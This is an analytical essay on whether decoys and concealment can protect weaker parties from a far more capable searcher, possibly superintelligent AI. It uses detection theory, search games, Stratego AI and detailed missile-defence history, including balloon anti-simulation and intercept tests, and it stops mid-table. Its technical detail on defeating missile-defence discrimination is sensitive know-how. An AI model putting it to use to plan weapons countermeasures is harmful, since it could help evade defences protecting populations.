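# Can decoys and concealment protect weaker agents from a far more capable searcher?

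## The question, and what limits any searcher

A weaker party can use decoys and concealment to survive a stronger one without matching its strength. Armies set inflatable tanks beside real ones, nuclear powers hide missile submarines in the deep ocean, network administrators plant fake servers among working ones, and people who fear reprisal publish under pseudonyms. Each of these contests has a hider, which tries not to be found, and a searcher, which looks for the hider in order to act against it. The hider can also be the attacker. When a nuclear warhead flies through space among decoys, the warhead is the hider and the missile defence trying to hit it is the searcher.

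Nearly all the evidence about decoys and concealment comes from hiders and searchers of roughly equal intelligence. The question here is how much protection would remain if the searcher were far more intelligent, up to the case of a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has observed that case, but some limits on searching follow from probability theory and arithmetic, so they apply to any searcher. Other limits apply only to the searchers that have existed so far.

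A decoy is a cheap object, machine or record that its maker wants the searcher to mistake for the real one. An object's signature is everything about it that the searcher's sensors can measure, such as heat, radar reflection, motion or writing style. Signature matching means making real and fake objects give the same measurements, either by building decoys that look real or by anti-simulation, the engineers' term for disguising the real object as a decoy. Discrimination is the searcher's task of telling the real object from decoys, debris and background. JASON's *MDA Discrimination* (2010), a study by a group of scientists who advise the US government, describes the classic countermeasure to missile defence as a decoy that leads the interceptor to mistake it for a warhead, or to mistake a warhead for a decoy. Dispersal means spreading what the hider wants to protect over many places, so that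 the searcher must find all of them to destroy it.

### Three ways to be more capable

A searcher may be more capable in three different ways. It may draw better inferences from the same data. It may gather more data, with more sensors, closer and more often. Or it may have more means to act on its suspicions, so that it can follow up even weak ones. Superior intelligence improves inference directly, but it provides sensors and weapons only through invention, money and time. Even a brilliant analyst who has only ten blurred photographs is limited by the information they contain.

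The likelihood ratio measures how much a sensor reading helps a searcher tell a real object from a decoy. It is the probability of getting that reading from a real object divided by the probability of getting it from a decoy. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the object is real after the reading equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A reading that real objects produce nine times as often as decoys do multiplies the odds by nine, while a reading that both produce equally often leaves the odds unchanged and doesn't help the searcher tell them apart.

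No detector can make better use of an observation than one that decides by the likelihood ratio. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) restates the classical proof of this for telling machine-written text from human text, a problem with the same mathematical form as telling decoys from warheads. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) works out the lowest error rate the best detector can reach if it has the exact probability of each text under each source and the two sources are equally likely beforehand. That rate is ½ × (1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions are, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they never produce the same observation. At a distance of 0, even the best detector is wrong half the time. A more capable searcher with the same observation cannot get below this minimum,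 because the overlap between the distributions is a property of the observation.

Actual searchers often perform far below this ceiling. Schnell recounts a 2023 test in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 human-written essays by non-native speakers of English. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of them. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained machine writing. The detectors had been picking up predictable wording, which is a real statistical trait but a poor sign of who wrote the text. Another group built detectors for a single standardised exam and reported near-perfect separation of human and machine writing. A hider can't tell from a searcher's failure whether the signatures match or that searcher measured the wrong thing, and so can easily mistake the failure for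 safety.

### What repeated looks do

Suppose one real object travels with 19 decoys, and a good sensor flags 90% of real objects and 10% of decoys. Before any look, the odds that a given object is real are 1 to 19. A flag multiplies those odds by 9, making them 9 to 19, so a flagged object is still probably a decoy. There are so many decoys that the false alarms outnumber the true one. Further flags on the same object quickly raise the odds that it is real, provided the sensor's errors on each look are independent.

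| Independent flags on the same object | Odds that it is real | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| 2 | 81 to 19 | 81% |
| 3 | 729 to 19 | 97.5% |

Better decoys slow the process without stopping it. If the decoys improve until the sensor flags 55% of real objects and 45% of decoys, it does barely better than guessing. The searcher then needs roughly 300 looks on average to get from 19 to 1 against to 19 to 1 in favour, compared with three or four with the better sensor. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the number of independent samples needed grows as one over the square of the total variation distance, so halving that distance means the searcher needs about four times as many looks. Their example is a social media account, where one post may reveal nothing about whether a bot runs it, but a few thousand may settle the question.

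If the decoys match the real thing perfectly, every reading has a likelihood ratio of one, so even after a thousand looks the probability that any given object is real is still 1 in 20.

Both results depend on assumptions that may not hold, one on independent errors and the other on a perfect match. Errors are not independent when the same cause produces them each time, as when paint that fools a camera at noon fools it again at one o'clock. Schnell notes that extra text can never make the best classifier worse, but that its error is not guaranteed to fall towards zero. A perfect match has to cover every measurement the searcher can make, including those the hider has never heard of. The best-known attempt at such a match is hiding a warhead in a balloon among empty balloons. Mathematicians have proved how close a hider can come for some kinds of secret communication, but in most other settings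 the hider has to guess.

A searcher can also change what there is to observe through active probing, which means doing something to an object, such as touching, heating or querying it, to see how it responds. Schnell contrasts a detector reading an essay with the interrogator in Alan Turing's imitation game, who tries to tell a machine from a person by asking questions. The detector has a fixed set of words to work with, while the interrogator can use each answer to choose the next question and look for the one on which the two respondents differ most. Choosing freely can't do worse than a fixed list, because the interrogator could always ask the questions on that list. The same idea appears in weapons research, where *Comparison of Laser and Neutral Particle Beam Discrimination* (Canavan, 1989) compared the two beams as ways of sorting decoys from real targets. To withstand probing, a decoy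 has to respond like the real thing as well as resemble it. Each further property it must copy makes it more expensive to build, until the decoy is simply a second real object.

### Shooting at everything

The searcher cannot infer which of the 20 matched objects in the example is real. With 20 reliable shots, though, it can hit them all without needing to know, and with ten it hits the real one half the time. Against perfect decoys, the searcher's success therefore depends on how many shots it has, not on how well it can tell objects apart. The important measure is then the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by the other. If a decoy costs $1,000 and a shot costs $50,000, the searcher must spend 50 times what the hider spent to cancel each added decoy.

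Recent drone warfare shows how lopsided the cost ratio can be and how quickly it can change. The same comparison applies to Iran's Shahed attack drones, although they are weapons rather than decoys. IBTimes UK's *$20K Drones Vs. $4M Patriot Missiles* reports an estimate by Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, that for every dollar Iran spent on a Shahed, the United Arab Emirates spent about $20 to $28 shooting it down. Ukraine developed interceptor drones against the Shahed that cost about $1,000 to $2,000 each, according to Fortune (2026). Against a $20,000 Shahed, that is 5 to 10 cents on the dollar if every interceptor hits. Ukraine found a cheaper way to shoot down the same drone, and one would expect a more intelligent searcher to be good at finding such savings.

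American officials made this ratio a formal test for missile defence in the 1980s. *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022) traces the test to the diplomat Paul Nitze, who proposed that a defence should be "cost effective at the margin", meaning that adding to it should cost less than overcoming the addition. JASON doubted that defences could meet this standard. It judged that an attacker with reasonable time, money and expertise can in principle field countermeasures that the defence cannot handle at any reasonable marginal cost.

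Costlow objects that nothing special about missile defence justifies judging it by the cost-exchange ratio alone. Peter Mitchell, an air defence officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that an interceptor's price should be compared with the loss it prevents, so a $4 million missile is cheap if it saves a $2.5 billion destroyer. I think this is right, and it is bad for hiders, because a favourable ratio deters only a searcher who is counting money and might prefer to spend it elsewhere. A searcher who is rich enough and wants the target badly enough will spend 50 times as much as the hider.

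### Hiding at random

Besides using decoys, a hider can choose among many places that look alike from outside, so that the searcher has no clues to examine. Game theory offers a guarantee for this strategy. If the hider picks one of N such places uniformly at random, a searcher who can check k of them finds the hider with probability k/N, whichever k it checks. Knowing the hider's psychology, history and method does not help, because every place is still equally likely. The hider cannot do better, since a searcher who also picks at random finds it with probability k/N wherever it hides. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a minimax solution, because each side has made its worst case as good as it can be.

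The guarantee still holds in some more complicated cases. In *Searching for Multiple Objects in Multiple Locations* (2017), the hider distributes several objects among boxes that all take equal effort to search. The best plan is again to choose uniformly at random, this time among all possible arrangements. This differs from choosing a box at random for each object separately. With two objects and two boxes there are three arrangements, and the hider should use each a third of the time, which puts both objects in the same box two times in three.

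Searches can also miss. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023) gives each box a search time t and a probability α that a search finds a hider who is there. If the searcher knew which box the hider was in, it would need t/α on average. If it doesn't know and both sides play optimally, the expected time lies between the largest t/α for any box and the sum of t/α over all boxes. The expected time reaches that sum if the hider can change boxes unseen after every failed search. For 100 identical boxes that each take an hour to search without error, a hider who stays put lasts 50.5 hours on average, and one who keeps moving lasts 100. A better searcher can lower t and raise α. If it can search a box in a minute, both averages shrink sixtyfold. The guarantee therefore limits what the searcher can gain by guessing well, but it doesn't limit k.

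### How badly people do it

All this assumes that the hider chooses at random, which people left to themselves do not do. In the hide-and-seek experiments that *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames* analyses, players chose among four positions with labels such as A, B, A, A. Random choice was the only equilibrium, but hiders favored the least conspicuous position, the A in the middle. Seekers chose it even more often, so they won significantly more than they would have in equilibrium. In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) had 52 students each play 300 rounds against a program that did little more than count which move a player tended to make after a given run of moves. It beat more than 95% of them, one by 198 wins to 47. According to *Characterizing human random-sequence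 generation in competitive and non-competitive environments using Lempel–Ziv complexity*, however, people who play with feedback can produce sequences that its compression test cannot distinguish from a computer's, though they lose this skill once they leave the game.

A hider choosing among equally good places can avoid being predictable by rolling a die and obeying it. That isn't enough in Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns what an enemy piece is only when two pieces fight. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. DeepMind spent years and, by a later estimate, $3 million to $4.5 million of computing on a Stratego system that top players could still beat. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system, Ataraxos, which was trained for less than $8,000. Ataraxos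 played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4.

Ataraxos uses a network to estimate what each hidden piece is from the visible play. Before every move it samples complete boards consistent with those estimates, plays its candidate moves forward on each, and favours the moves that do well on average. When the researchers replaced the learned estimates with crude ones suited to an opponent who moves at random, its rating fell by about 70 points, enough to lose roughly six games in ten to the full version. Estimating the hidden pieces well therefore mattered, though the weakened version was still very strong. The conditions of the series also favoured Niemeijer, because Ataraxos did not adapt to his habits, he knew this, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses in its play.

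Niemeijer scored 15%, counting draws as half a win. Yet Stratego is symmetrical, so a minimax strategy exists that would score at least 50%, averaged over who moves first, against any opponent, including Ataraxos or a superintelligence. No human can play that strategy, because it is far too intricate to compute by hand. Choosing at random is no substitute, because arrangements differ in strength and every move reveals information. Ataraxos itself became much weaker when the researchers made it choose its opening arrangements uniformly at random. AI has also beaten top human players at other games with hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports victories of 189–67 and 32–18 over the two strongest human players of an online strategy game.

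Ataraxos was also better at hiding than its human opponents. Players who faced it said that its arrangements were less predictable than human ones and that its pieces were harder to read. The same kind of computation helps with both searching and hiding, which suggests that a weaker party with even modest AI could hide much better than its members would unaided.

### When preparations leak

A hider is usually neither perfectly concealed nor in plain view, and the searcher gets partial, unreliable glimpses. Kuhle (2024), in *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, models this with matching pennies, a game in which each side picks one of two actions, and one side wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Before acting, each side gets a hint about the other's plan. If one side's hints are right with probability 3/4 and the other's with probability 2/3, and both must agree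 to fight, the side with better hints wins 60% of the fights. If that side can force a fight whenever its hint looks good, it wins 75%.

Kuhle then adds decoys. With some probability, a false signal replaces the true hint, and the searcher cannot tell which it received. His formula implies that if a searcher can force the fight and reads true hints correctly 3/4 of the time, decoys that get through one time in three reduce it to a coin toss. If it reads every true hint correctly, decoys must get through half the time to have the same effect. Decoys can push a searcher below a coin toss only if it doesn't suspect them, because a searcher that knew the signals were usually false would bet against them.

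The model's weak point is that it assumes the decoys' success rate stays the same however clever the searcher is. The cases in later sections test that assumption. It also matters whether the searcher suspects deception. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) surveys models, called hypergames, in which attacker and defender each have their own picture of the game. The defender benefits because the attacker's picture is wrong, for instance because it omits some of the defender's moves. That protection depends on the searcher's ignorance, and I expect a much more intelligent searcher to overcome it early. Protection that comes from matched signatures or unbiased random choices holds even after the searcher has worked out the scheme.

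### Dispersal, and the flaw that everyone shares

The last resource is numbers. Suppose 100 groups hide separately, and the searcher finds each with probability 99%. If the searches succeed or fail independently, the chance that it finds all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one group survives with probability 63%. With 1,000 groups, at least one is almost certain to survive. But the hiders need more groups as the searcher improves. If it finds each group with probability 99.9%, the chance that at least one of 100 groups survives drops below 10%, and it takes about 1,000 groups to bring that chance back to 63%.

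All of this depends on the assumption that the searcher finds or misses each group independently. At the opposite extreme, all the groups use the same model of radio, and there is a 99% chance that the searcher can trace it. Each group still has a 1% chance of surviving, but the groups are now lost or saved together, so the chance that anyone survives is also 1%, whether there are 100 groups or a million. A less severe shared weakness also limits survival. If there is a 50% chance that one membership list, supplier or talkative courier leads the searcher to every group, the chance that anyone survives cannot exceed 50%, however many groups there are. Adding groups may even lower that limit, since each new group is another chance for the list to leak.

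## Warheads hidden among balloons in space

A long-range ballistic missile flies for about half an hour but runs its engines for only the first few minutes. During this boost phase, it is a single large object with a very hot exhaust. The engines then stop, and the missile releases its warhead, which coasts through space for about twenty minutes in the midcourse phase. In the final phase, re-entry, the warhead falls back into the atmosphere and reaches its target within a couple of minutes.

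The midcourse phase gives a defence the most time to aim, but it also suits decoys, because there is almost no air to slow light objects more than heavy ones. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier object, but that object is also proportionally harder to accelerate, so its mass doesn't affect how fast it falls. A one-tonne warhead and an inflated balloon that leave the missile at the same speed and in the same direction therefore follow the same path until they reach the atmosphere. Decoys for this phase can weigh very little, so one missile can carry dozens of them beside its warhead.

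Whether such decoys would work became a political question in 2000, when President Bill Clinton had to decide whether to deploy a national missile defence. *Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, and the Security Studies Program at MIT, examined the system in the full form planned for 2010 or later. The system would use ground radars and satellites with infrared sensors to choose targets. Up to 250 interceptors would each carry a kill vehicle, a small craft that homes in on an object and destroys it by hitting it at about 10 kilometres a second. The expected attacker was a country such as North Korea, with tens of missiles at most.

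In *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System* (2000), Gronlund and ten other physicists and engineers assumed that every component performed as well as the laws of physics allow. Their conclusions are therefore unusually relevant to a far more capable searcher, but only if it has the same sensors.

### Imitation and anti-simulation

The obvious decoy is a lightweight copy of the warhead. To fool the planned defence, it would need to match the warhead's shape, radar reflection, temperature, spin and wobble. If the attacker overlooks some small difference, every copy has the same flaw and the warhead stands out as the one object without it. The attacker can reduce this risk by making the decoys differ slightly from one another as well as from the warhead, a method called signature diversity, so that the warhead is not the only object that looks different.

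In anti-simulation, the attacker disguises the warhead as well as using decoys. In the version that Sessler and colleagues studied, the attacker puts the warhead inside a metal-coated balloon and releases it among many empty ones. Balloons that resemble each other are easier to make than decoys that imitate a bare warhead. A defence faced with hundreds of objects also starts by discarding those that look nothing like a warhead so that it can study the rest, and may therefore discard the balloon with the warhead inside. The attacker can make this mistake more likely by adding a decoy that looks like a bare warhead.

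If the defence cannot tell warheads from decoys, only the number of interceptors matters. Sessler and colleagues imagine ten missiles that together release two warheads and 500 decoys. If each of the 250 interceptors hits a different object, each warhead has slightly more than a 50% chance of escaping, and at least one gets through about three times in four. The real odds would be worse for the defence, which reportedly planned to fire up to four interceptors at each target to allow for misses. At four per target, it could engage only about 62 of the 502 objects, or one in eight. It might also hold some interceptors back in case the first ten missiles carried only decoys and the warheads came later.

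### What the sensors can measure

Radar waves do not pass through even a thin layer of metal, so a radar detects only the skin of a metal-coated balloon, not what is inside. The planned radars could measure an object's length, some of its structure and how strongly it reflects radar waves, but the attacker chooses all of these when it makes the balloon.

Infrared sensors could detect a warhead inside a balloon by its effect on the temperature of the balloon's skin. The warhead is so massive that it stays close to its launch temperature throughout the flight. The thin skin settles within minutes at the temperature where it radiates as much heat as it absorbs. In sunlight, that temperature depends mainly on the surface finish and can vary by more than 300 degrees Celsius from one finish to another. If the attacker chooses a finish that keeps the skin near the warhead's temperature, almost no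 heat flows between them, and the sensors have almost nothing to detect. Slightly different finishes on the other balloons make their temperatures vary too, which hides any small effect that remains.

In the Earth's shadow, a balloon's finish hardly affects its temperature, and an empty spherical balloon cools to about −93°C. A balloon with a room-temperature warhead inside stays several degrees warmer. The attacker can warm the empty balloons to match or insulate the warhead. By the study's calculation, insulation can reduce the difference to about half a degree. Balloons of different shapes would differ in temperature by ten degrees or more anyway.

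Suppose the temperatures of the empty balloons are spread evenly over ten degrees, and the warhead adds half a degree to whichever balloon holds it. The temperature distributions of loaded and empty balloons then overlap by 95%. If a balloon is equally likely to be loaded or empty, the best possible detector using only temperature is wrong 47.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Measuring the same balloon again doesn't help, because its temperature stays the same.

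If a searcher could work out from each balloon's shape and surface how warm the balloon should be when empty, it could look for the one that is half a degree too warm. Sessler and colleagues argue that the defence could not know the surfaces exactly and that temperature varies across each balloon. For a similar balloon satellite in sunlight, NASA had calculated a difference of about 50 degrees between the hottest and coldest points. A more intelligent searcher with better models and sensors than those of 2000 could partly overcome both obstacles.

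Visible light adds little. A camera in space records sunlight reflected from a balloon's skin, which the attacker designs, and it records none while the balloons are in the Earth's shadow. If the balloons already differ in shape and finish, a difference in brightness doesn't reveal which one holds the warhead.

Motion is harder to disguise. A loose warhead would knock against its balloon, denting it or changing its speed and spin. Sessler and colleagues could not easily judge whether the radars would recognise these effects. The attacker can avoid them by fixing the warhead to its balloon, but the balloon then spins and wobbles like a heavy body. The researchers argue that empty balloons can spin and wobble too, and that the attacker can make some of them show the signs a defence would look for.

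This argument is weaker than the one about heat, because it relies on the attacker's ingenuity and no comparable calculation supports it. A long radar record of a moving object contains a lot of information, and a better analyst might find a pattern that the attacker never thought to copy. The analyst would still have to guess what a loaded balloon looks like, because it would never have observed one. Watching the balloons leave the missile would reveal which one held the warhead, but the planned sensors would be too far away to distinguish objects so close together.

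### When the air comes back

The disguise begins to fail when the balloons reach the atmosphere. Air slows an object at a rate of ½ρv²CA/m, where ρ is the density of the air, v the object's speed, A its frontal area, m its mass and C a number that depends on its shape. If two balloons differ only in mass, one that is a thousand times lighter slows a thousand times faster. At an altitude of 250 kilometres, where the air is extremely thin, a very light balloon has already slowed by about 1 metre per second more than one that holds a warhead. For a balloon ten times heavier than the light one, the difference is about a tenth of that. The radars could measure speed towards or away from them very precisely, but sideways motion much less precisely.

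This information comes late. The designers hoped that the kill vehicle would work down to 130 kilometres, but an interceptor needs time to get there. In one of the study's examples, a missile flies from North Korea to San Francisco, and the nearest useful interceptors are in North Dakota, at least six and a half minutes away. They would have to launch while the balloons were still about 1,050 kilometres up, far too high for the air to have separated the light ones from the heavy ones. The defence would therefore have to decide how many interceptors to launch before it knew how many balloons would remain suspect after that separation.

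The attacker can make the warhead harder to pick out by adding weight to some of the empty balloons, so that they keep pace with the loaded one for longer. Because the missile can carry only a limited weight, heavier decoys mean fewer of them. A decoy that could match the warhead all the way to the ground would need roughly the same mass, or rockets to compensate for being lighter.

Air drag works like active probing because it pushes on every object, and each object's response shows whether it is heavy. A searcher that could push on the balloons while they were still in space could run the same test and have more time to act on the result. The planned defence could not do this, and the study's conclusions apply only to a defence that watches and then shoots.

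### Why the defence starts behind

The United States was far richer and more technically advanced than the countries it worried about. Sessler and colleagues give four reasons why this advantage would not be enough, and some would hold up better than others against a more intelligent defender.

One advantage for the attacker is that the defence commits first. Its radars and interceptors take years to build, and their general characteristics become known during that time. The attacker can wait and design its decoys for the system being built. The defence may learn something by watching the attacker's flight tests, but the attacker can stage misleading ones. This advantage lasts only as long as the defence is slow to change. A more intelligent defender could redesign its system faster, though it would still have to build the radars.

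The defence must also work the first time. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired missiles for more than a month, which gave the United States time to modify its Patriot missile defence. A nuclear attack would probably be over in hours, or at most a few days. This would be less of a problem for a searcher that can learn from very few examples, but it might not have any before the attack.

The defence also has the harder task. The attacker follows a plan prepared in advance, while the defence has to observe, decide and act in well under 30 minutes, and then hit an object a few metres long. The American system of 1975 had an easier job, because its interceptors carried nuclear explosives and only had to come within a few kilometres of their target. Greater intelligence would probably help most with this task, since much of the difficulty lies in interpreting data quickly.

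The last reason is that the defence must stop nearly every nuclear warhead, because even a quarter of them would do terrible damage if they got through. The Pentagon reportedly wanted to be 95% confident that its system would be 95% effective. Greater intelligence might help the defence meet this standard but would not lower it, because the standard comes from the weapons' destructive power. Such a standard favours whichever side can tolerate failures, which isn't always the hider. This attacker can lose most of its warheads and still destroy a city, but a family hiding from a searcher that wants to kill it cannot tolerate being found even once.

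### Decoys that need no secrecy

Secrecy helps an attacker, but the best decoys work without it. Sessler and colleagues report that American experts considered some of the countermeasures of the 1960s "spy-proof", meaning that they would work even if the Soviet Union learned everything about them. For that reason, the United States did not classify all of them as top secret.

Well-matched balloons come close to this ideal. A spy could give the defence the full design, the number of balloons and the range of their temperatures, and the defence would still not know which balloon held the warhead. If the attacker picks that balloon at random, the defence can't work it out from the attacker's habits either. By contrast, a plan that relies on the defence discarding balloons because they don't look like warheads fails once a spy reveals it, because the defence will stop discarding them.

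Even a decoy that works when the defence knows its design works only against a particular set of sensors and weapons. A defence that learns the design early enough can look for a property the attacker failed to match, which for the balloons is mass, and build an instrument to measure it. How long the protection lasts then depends on how quickly the defence can invent, build and deploy that instrument, and a far more intelligent searcher would presumably invent it faster.

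### Rubin's objections

In July 2000 Uzi Rubin, an engineer who had led Israel's Arrow missile defence programme, circulated a critique of the study. Eight of the study's authors replied on 1 September, the day Clinton announced that he would not authorise deployment. *Response to Uzi Rubin’s “Comments on the UCS Report on Countermeasures”* (Dietz, Fetter and colleagues, 2000) quotes Rubin as having checked some of the key calculations and found them "entirely correct if somewhat conservative", but he disputed the study's assumptions.

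Rubin complained that the study set no upper limit on the attacker's skill, which put a poor country "in the league of a superpower". Dietz and colleagues reply that they did set one. They assume an attacker that can build an intercontinental missile, a nuclear warhead small enough to fit on it and a casing that survives re-entry, because those abilities made Washington want a defence. They add that American intelligence agencies had listed simple balloon decoys among the technologies readily available to such countries. This answers the charge as Rubin put it, but it doesn't show that a country with those abilities could also make decoys that work.

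He next argued that the devices were easy to conceive but hard to build. A balloon has to fit around a warhead that is bolted and wired to its missile, survive the launch and then inflate without tearing. Dietz and colleagues offer an engineering solution to each difficulty. They also note that the balloons would need a protective shroud during launch, and that North Korea had already flown one on a rocket in 1998. In their view, the devices only have to be simple compared with a nuclear missile, and they make a good case that a country able to build the missile could build the balloons.

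They are less convincing on whether it could know that the balloons would fool the defence. *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, a history from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how often experienced engineers got this wrong. The US Navy spent nearly three years on decoys and jammers for its Polaris missile, then found that they could not counter the defence around Moscow. The jammers and the chaff, strips of wire that reflect radar, were made for the wrong frequencies, and the decoys were too small for the Soviet radars to notice. In a Soviet trial in 1961, the operators of an experimental defence distinguished the real missile from inflatable decoys and intercepted it, at least according to the defence's designer. By 1969 the US Air Force had concluded that the least risky way through a sophisticated defence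 was to send only real warheads.

These programmes had a harder task in some respects. The Moscow defence used nuclear interceptors, which could destroy many light decoys at once, and some of them worked inside the atmosphere. But other hiders also need to check their disguises against the searcher's sensors, and the United States spent heavily on radars that imitated Soviet ones. Gronlund answers that the balloons can be tested on the ground and from aircraft, and that countries like North Korea don't insist on high reliability. The United States declared North Korea's Nodong missile operational after a single test flight. Gronlund's answer is fair for a country that wants to deter an enemy, since the enemy can't be sure the decoys will fail, but it is much weaker for a hider whose survival depends on the decoys working.

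Dietz and colleagues accept a similar point about Russia and China. Rubin asked why those countries should worry about a defence that the study considered useless. Dietz and colleagues replied that the countries' scientists would see its weakness, but their leaders would doubt that the United States would spend billions on something that didn't work, and would build up their forces to be safe. This suggests that a country with good decoys may still not trust them.

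Rubin's third objection was that the study assumed the defence would stay fixed while the attacker kept inventing countermeasures. Dietz and colleagues answer that they assessed the complete system the Pentagon was planning, which the Pentagon said could handle complex countermeasures, and that they also considered some modifications. Any larger change would take years, and the attacker could see it coming. Gronlund concedes that the objection is "a valid point" but says it does not change the study's conclusions. She is right about the system planned in 2000, but the reply does not hold for decoys and defences in general, because an attacker that has built its decoys is also committed to their design.

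CSIS points out that a defence may be able to update the software it uses to tell warheads from decoys faster than an attacker can design and verify a new decoy, and without the attacker knowing. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that there is "no static answer" to whether defences can beat countermeasures. The answer depends on what each side spends and what it knows about the other. A searcher that improves quickly could take away much of the hider's advantage from committing last.

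Rubin also suggested that the defence measure the missile's exact speed as its engines stopped. The heavy warhead hardly recoils when the missile pushes a light balloon away, so the defence could predict the warhead's path and pick out the object that followed it. Dietz and colleagues object that the missile's spent final stage is heavy too, and that the defence would not know its mass. This defeats the simple version of the idea. But when the warhead and the spent stage push apart, they must recoil in opposite directions whatever their masses. A searcher that tracked every piece precisely enough could use this to narrow down which objects might be the warhead, unless thrusters had disturbed the motion.

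### What Chevaline cost

Rubin also asked why the United States and Britain had not adopted anti-simulation if it was so good. Dietz and colleagues replied that the Moscow defence relied on radar alone, so simpler decoys were enough, and that its nuclear interceptors would have made balloons less useful. Both sides seem to have overlooked Chevaline, a British system that the original study had described only a few months earlier.

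Chevaline was an upgrade to the Polaris missiles on Britain's submarines, meant to get warheads past the defence around Moscow. Sessler and colleagues, drawing on published reports, describe a manoeuvring carrier that released two warheads and several heavy decoys on different paths. Balloons enclosed both the warheads and the heavy decoys, and many empty balloons flew with them. Small thrusters on the decoys made up for air drag. The design combined anti-simulation with an expensive solution to the problem of re-entry. It also reduced firepower, since each missile had previously carried three warheads.

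Secret debates about improving Britain's Polaris missiles began in the late 1960s, but the resulting system, Chevaline, did not enter service until 1982 (Baylis and Stoddart, 2003, *Britain and the Chevaline Project*). The defence minister Viscount Trenchard told the Lords that its estimated cost had risen from £240 million in 1974 to about £1,000 million by 1980 (Hansard, 1982). He blamed inflation and the difficulty of estimating work "at the frontiers of technology".

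Inflation explains only part of the increase. By 1980, British prices were nearly two and a half times their 1974 level, which would have brought the original estimate to about £580 million. The actual figure of £1,000 million was some 70% higher. Even this understates the growth because, according to an answer in Hansard, the total included money spent in earlier years, when prices were lower.

The entire Polaris force cost £165 million to run in 1980 (Hansard, 1980), so the upgrade cost as much as six years of operating it. Hansard (1985) puts the original Polaris programme at very roughly £3,300 million in the prices of that time, and Chevaline together with new rocket motors at £2,000 million. These were the costs for an experienced nuclear power with close American help.

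Chevaline shows that the price of a single decoy can be a poor guide to the cost of deception. An extra balloon is cheap, but it can cost far more to learn how the enemy's sensors might tell a balloon from a warhead, design the first balloon that matches, and test it. A simpler balloon might cost less than Chevaline, which had to face nuclear interceptors and work during re-entry. A country defending its last-resort deterrent also wants more certainty than one making a threat.

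A hider must pay most of the cost of its decoys before they give it any protection, and it may have to pay again when the searcher changes its sensors. According to CSIS, Stanley Orman, Chevaline's chief engineer, recalled that the work required detailed knowledge of the Soviet defences and their weak spots. Britain retired its last Polaris submarines in 1996 without ever finding out whether the decoys would have fooled the radars around Moscow.

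## How well missile defences have told warheads from decoys

Britain never found out whether Chevaline's decoys would have worked, but since 1997 the United States has run many tests in which it sent kill vehicles towards mock warheads in space, often with balloon decoys beside them. The kill vehicles have destroyed the warhead in slightly more than half of these tests. However, in every successful test with decoys up to 2018, the decoys looked different from the warhead, and engineers had loaded information about the expected objects into the kill vehicle's computer beforehand.

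### The 1997 sensor test

In June 1997 a kill vehicle flew past a mock warhead and a group of decoys to record how they looked to an infrared sensor. It did not try to hit any of them. Boeing was developing the kill vehicle, and its subcontractor TRW had written the software meant to pick out the warhead. According to *Missile Defense* (2002), a review by GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, the two companies reported that the test met its main objectives despite some abnormalities in the sensor.

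Nira Schwartz, an engineer fired by TRW, sued the company, alleging that it had faked work on the project. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, took up the matter in 2000 and wrote to the White House. He alleged that the data showed no reliable difference between the warhead and the decoys, and that the contractors and the Pentagon had hidden this failure.

The GAO investigators found no fraud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*. They judged that the contractors' reports, taken together, conveyed the results and the system's limitations, but criticised their vague and favourable language. Fox News' *GAO: 1997 Missile Defense Test Was Flawed* lists several more damaging findings. Because of sensor malfunctions and other problems, the contractors had analysed only about 12 of more than 60 seconds of data. Towards the end of the flight the software began to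 identify a decoy as the warhead, and the contractors left that part out of the analysis. The engineering team that reviewed the test for the Pentagon never checked whether the data were accurate or whether the software could tell the objects apart.

The contractors may have had good reasons for rejecting most of the data, but the rest is poor evidence that the software works if analysts chose it after the flight and left out the seconds in which the software was wrong. Postol's charge of deliberate concealment went further than GAO's findings, but his doubt about the software was reasonable because nobody had independently shown that it could tell warheads from decoys.

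The software also relied on advance information. It compared each object's signal with stored "reference data", which GAO described as a collection of features that the objects "are expected to display during flight". This is a sound way to use likelihood ratios if the engineers know what the warhead and the decoys look like, but an enemy would not provide that information. The Pentagon and the contractors dismissed GAO's criticisms as irrelevant because the Pentagon had since chosen a different kill vehicle, made by Raytheon. But later tests also relied on advance information.

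### Twenty attempts to hit the warhead

Wright (2019), in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018*, pieced together what flew in each of the first 18 intercept tests of the programme that became Ground-based Midcourse Defense. That system now protects the United States with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California.

| Date | Decoys beside the mock warhead | Brightness compared with the warhead | Result |
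|---|---|---|---|
| October 1999 | One 2.2-metre balloon | About 6 times | Hit |
| 2000 | The same type of balloon | Not tested, as the kill vehicles failed | Two misses |
| 2001 | One 1.7-metre balloon | Probably more than 3 times | Two hits |
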